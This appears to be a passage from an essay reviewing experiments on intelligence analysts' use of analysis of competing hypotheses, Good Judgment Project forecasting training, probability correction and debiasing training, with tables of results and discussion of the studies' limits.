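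Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, report an experiment on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses and were told to use the method. The others could work however they liked and took the course after the experiment.

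The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 features were in each tribe, and which of the features the man had. If we treat the features as independent, as the experimenters did, we can calculate the Bayesian answer and compare it with the grid's. The grid gives a tribe two points for each feature on which only 10% of its members match the man, one point for each on which 25% do, and none when more than 25% do.

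| Tribe | Share of population | Points against it in the grid | Probability if population shares are ignored | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 7 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 7 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 7 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

This way of scoring the grid does not separate the tribes at all. If an analyst also gives a point for answers that 40% of a tribe would give, Dengo rises to nine points but comes last, although it is the second most probable tribe. The population shares matter too, because an analyst who weighed the 12 features perfectly but forgot the shares would choose Acanda, the least probable tribe.

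Nine of the 25 trained analysts and 8 of the 24 untrained ones who gave a conclusion chose Conda, so neither group did much better than guessing. Only 3 trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 untrained ones. Ties were common, as we would expect from the table, and 20 of the 25 trained analysts ranked at least two tribes equally.

Most trained analysts did not follow the method fully. Only 5 relied solely on evidence against a tribe, while 19 also counted evidence in a tribe's favour, which is closer to what Bayes' rule requires. All but one marked their grids inconsistently, and 9 reached conclusions that did not match their own grids. The experiment therefore tested what analysts do after an ordinary course rather than the method as written, although following the method exactly would have helped little on this problem.

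The experimenters also asked for the probability of each tribe. The trained analysts' answers were off by an average of 0.26 and the untrained analysts' by 0.21. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by only 0.13. The trained analysts were much better at rating how useful each feature was, but better ratings went with more accurate probabilities only among the untrained analysts. The course seems to have taught analysts one visible step of good reasoning, rating the evidence, without teaching them to use it in reaching a conclusion.

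The gap between 0.26 and 0.21 could easily be due to chance. The experimenters would have needed about 85 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than it is evidence of harm.

Supporters of the method can object that real intelligence problems are much messier. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on a simple problem should work on a harder one. This is reasonable about the scoring, but their problem listed all the hypotheses in advance. The experiment therefore could not detect whether the instruction to list every hypothesis might prompt an analyst to consider an explanation she would have missed, as the mechanic misses a loose wire.

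Other evidence is limited. A 2008 study of 24 people by Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced confirmation bias only in participants without experience as analysts. A study of nine groups of students had no group working without the method, and another, of 27 engineers, compared it with techniques that were not designed for testing hypotheses. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) found no confirmation bias in either of its groups, so there was none for the method to reduce, and its participants also failed to apply the method properly.

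### Correcting the answers afterwards

The British analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have summed to 1, but on average they summed to 1.77 in the trained group and 1.54 in the untrained group. Each tribe was either friendly or hostile, and when asked only which kind of tribe the man came from, both groups gave probabilities that summed to about 1.

The experimenters corrected each analyst's answers by replacing them with the nearest coherent set. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. A simpler correction, dividing each answer by the total, reduced it to 0.13.

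De Bona and Staffel's theorem guarantees that such a correction improves accuracy. The experiment shows how large the improvement can be and how little knowledge it requires. When the experimenters applied the same correction to random numbers, the average error fell from 0.33 to 0.21. Much of the analysts' improvement came from removing an obvious excess. Even the corrected answers were little help in judging which tribe was more probable.

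Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 0.09, and averaging as few as three analysts gave most of this benefit. But averaging random answers reduced error by a similar amount, because they average out to about 25% for each tribe, which is a reasonable guess here. Averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random answers. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help, although it had in some earlier studies.

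An average error of 0.09 is still hardly better than the error of about 0.10 that an analyst would have made by copying out the population shares. Correction and averaging don't require anyone to think differently, so an organisation can use them without retraining its staff, but they cannot restore information that everyone ignored.

### Training forecasters

Forecasting world events is a harder test. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes an earlier study in which experts forecasting up to five years ahead from 1988 often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a tournament in which five university groups competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments as part of its entry.

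In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed. The experimenters randomly assigned some of them to about 45 minutes of training in probability, where they learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Others had no training, or learned to imagine and compare different futures. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

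The Brier score here runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes/no questions scores 0.50. The table compares forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| How people worked | Year | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 1 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| In teams | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
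| Alone | 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Training improved the score in every row. A forecaster who is right exactly as often as she expects to be would score 0.40 if she gave the likelier answer a probability of about 72% each time, and 0.36 if she could justify about 76%. The fall from 0.40 to 0.36 is therefore modest, but it is considerable for 45 minutes' work, and it lasted through a forecasting season of eight months or more. But in the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week of a question and no better in the last.

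The project ran the comparison for four years among people working alone, and the training never took more than an hour. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were better by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. Some forecasters returned each year and stayed in the same group, so the four results are not fully independent. Among new recruits in the last three years, the improvements were 10%, 3% and 7%. None of these is statistically significant alone at the usual threshold, but chance would produce three such results together less than 1% of the time.

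These four-year figures exclude anyone who answered too few questions. In the first year they cover 152 untrained people but only 119 with probability training, although the experiment's groups averaged about 177 people at the start. If the less committed trained forecasters were more likely to drop out of the comparison, their absence may have made the training look better than it was. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Mellers and colleagues also found an improvement when they analysed nearly everyone.

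People with sound training can score worse than untrained people on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Such events had happened in about 20% of four-month periods, so the best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained individuals. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have produced the same scores. The trained teams may still have reasoned better, but judging that requires an average over many questions.

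### Practice, teams and selection

Trained forecasters may have done better simply because they tried harder. In the first year they revised their forecasts slightly more often than untrained forecasters did, and in the third year they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for the untrained. Statistical analysis suggests this extra practice explains a small part of the benefit of training in some years. Training still had an effect after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early and how often people forecast. But people chose how much to practise, so those who practised more may have been keener or more able to begin with. An earlier year of forecasting without training did not significantly improve people's forecasts.

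Working in a team lowered scores by 0.06 to 0.08 in the table, about twice as much as training did. The experimenters assigned people to teams at random, so the improvement is not due to better forecasters choosing to join teams. But teams also received extra instruction in explaining forecasts and criticising them constructively, so the experiment measures the combined effect of teamwork and this instruction.

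The largest difference was between ordinary forecasters and the "superforecasters", the top 2% from the first year, whom the project grouped into elite teams for the second. They scored 0.19 in the middle weeks, compared with 0.28 for trained members of ordinary teams. They did not fall back towards the average, as would be expected if their earlier success had been luck. It is unknown how much their new teammates helped them, because the project had no comparable group of top forecasters working alone. They also made nearly eight forecasts per question, compared with fewer than two for members of ordinary teams. Their results don't measure how much someone of average ability would gain from the same training.

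It is also unclear which parts of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used to explain each forecast, and those who cited comparisons with similar past events were more accurate. But comparisons may be easier to find for easier questions. Those who cited reviews of past mistakes were less accurate, probably because people write such reviews after bad forecasts. The project had not tested each principle separately. In the first year, people working alone did about as well after a course on imagining different futures as after probability training. The course on imagining futures resembled what intelligence analysts already learn.

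### Training against particular biases

Early attempts to train people out of their biases had little success, according to *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), and many researchers turned instead to changing people's incentives or the way choices are presented. In the paper's two experiments, which followed people over time, a single training session produced medium to large reductions in bias. Dhami and colleagues describe one form of the training, a video game that measured each player's confirmation bias, explained it, and gave practice with personal feedback. The effect lasted at least two months.

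People who recognise a test of bias may be more careful during it than in ordinary life. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing training transfers to improve decision making in the field*, therefore tested 290 graduate students without warning. The students solved a business case about whether to enter a race, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Depending on how their courses were scheduled, some had already had the debiasing training and others had not.

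*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports, in the abstract on the journal society's website, that trained students were 19% less likely than untrained students to choose the worse option, which was the one that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Bownds (2019), in *Training to reduce cognitive biases*, quotes the abstract with 29%. If the lower figure is right and 80 of every 100 untrained students chose the worse option, about 65 of every 100 trained students did. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Debiasing Your Decisions*, adds that the effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11, and that trained students wrote fewer statements in favour of racing, the worse option.

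This is better evidence that training carries over to new tasks than another laboratory test would be, but the timetable is a weaker safeguard than random assignment because students in different classes may differ in other ways. The favoured hypothesis was also wrong in the only case used, so students could have improved by becoming more suspicious in general, without gaining better judgment. Ruling this out would have required a second case in which the evidence supported the favoured hypothesis and students who distrusted it would do worse.

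Training can overcorrect because people do not all err in the same direction. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were overconfident, so training that made them less confident helped. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were underconfident, and that making the probabilities more extreme would remove much of the error. The same training could have made those analysts' forecasts worse, as in Besharov's model of biases that offset one another.

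### Why some procedures helped and others did not

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses failed in the British experiment even though the analysts had exact figures for everything they needed, so bad inputs cannot explain the failure. The tournament's forecasters, by contrast, had to find their own evidence about unfamiliar countries. The procedures differed more in how they treated base rates. The forecasting course taught people to start from base rates, while the grid left them out, even though they determined the answer to the analysts' problem.

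That explanation fits some other results. In 2015 Mandel taught intelligence analysts to draw trees that use counts instead of probabilities, and their judgments became more coherent. The mechanic's tree would split 100 pumps into ten faulty and 90 sound ones, with the light on for nine of each. Nine of the 18 pumps with the light on are faulty, so the credence is 0.5, as before. This is the full Bayesian calculation in a form that makes the base rate hard to forget. People who learn it can therefore come closer to the ideal on small problems with known numbers, but Mandel's result does not show that they would forecast a war better.

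Feedback is a less certain explanation. Forecasters saw their Brier scores, and players of the video game learned about their own mistakes, while the British analysts attempted one problem and got no feedback on their accuracy before they answered. But untrained forecasters saw their scores too, so feedback alone cannot explain why trained forecasters did better. Feedback may have helped people use what they had been taught, but the tournament didn't test this, because all the trained forecasters saw their scores.

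Far too few studies have tested the grid and the forecasting course to show which feature explains the difference in their results. Most of the evidence about the grid's accuracy comes from two published analyses of one experiment, in which 50 analysts worked on a single problem. The forecasting results cover many more people and questions, but they come from one project, whose volunteers were well educated and willing to spend months on the task. A fair comparison would draw people from the same pool, teach each procedure to a separate group, give half of each group feedback, and score everyone on the same questions.
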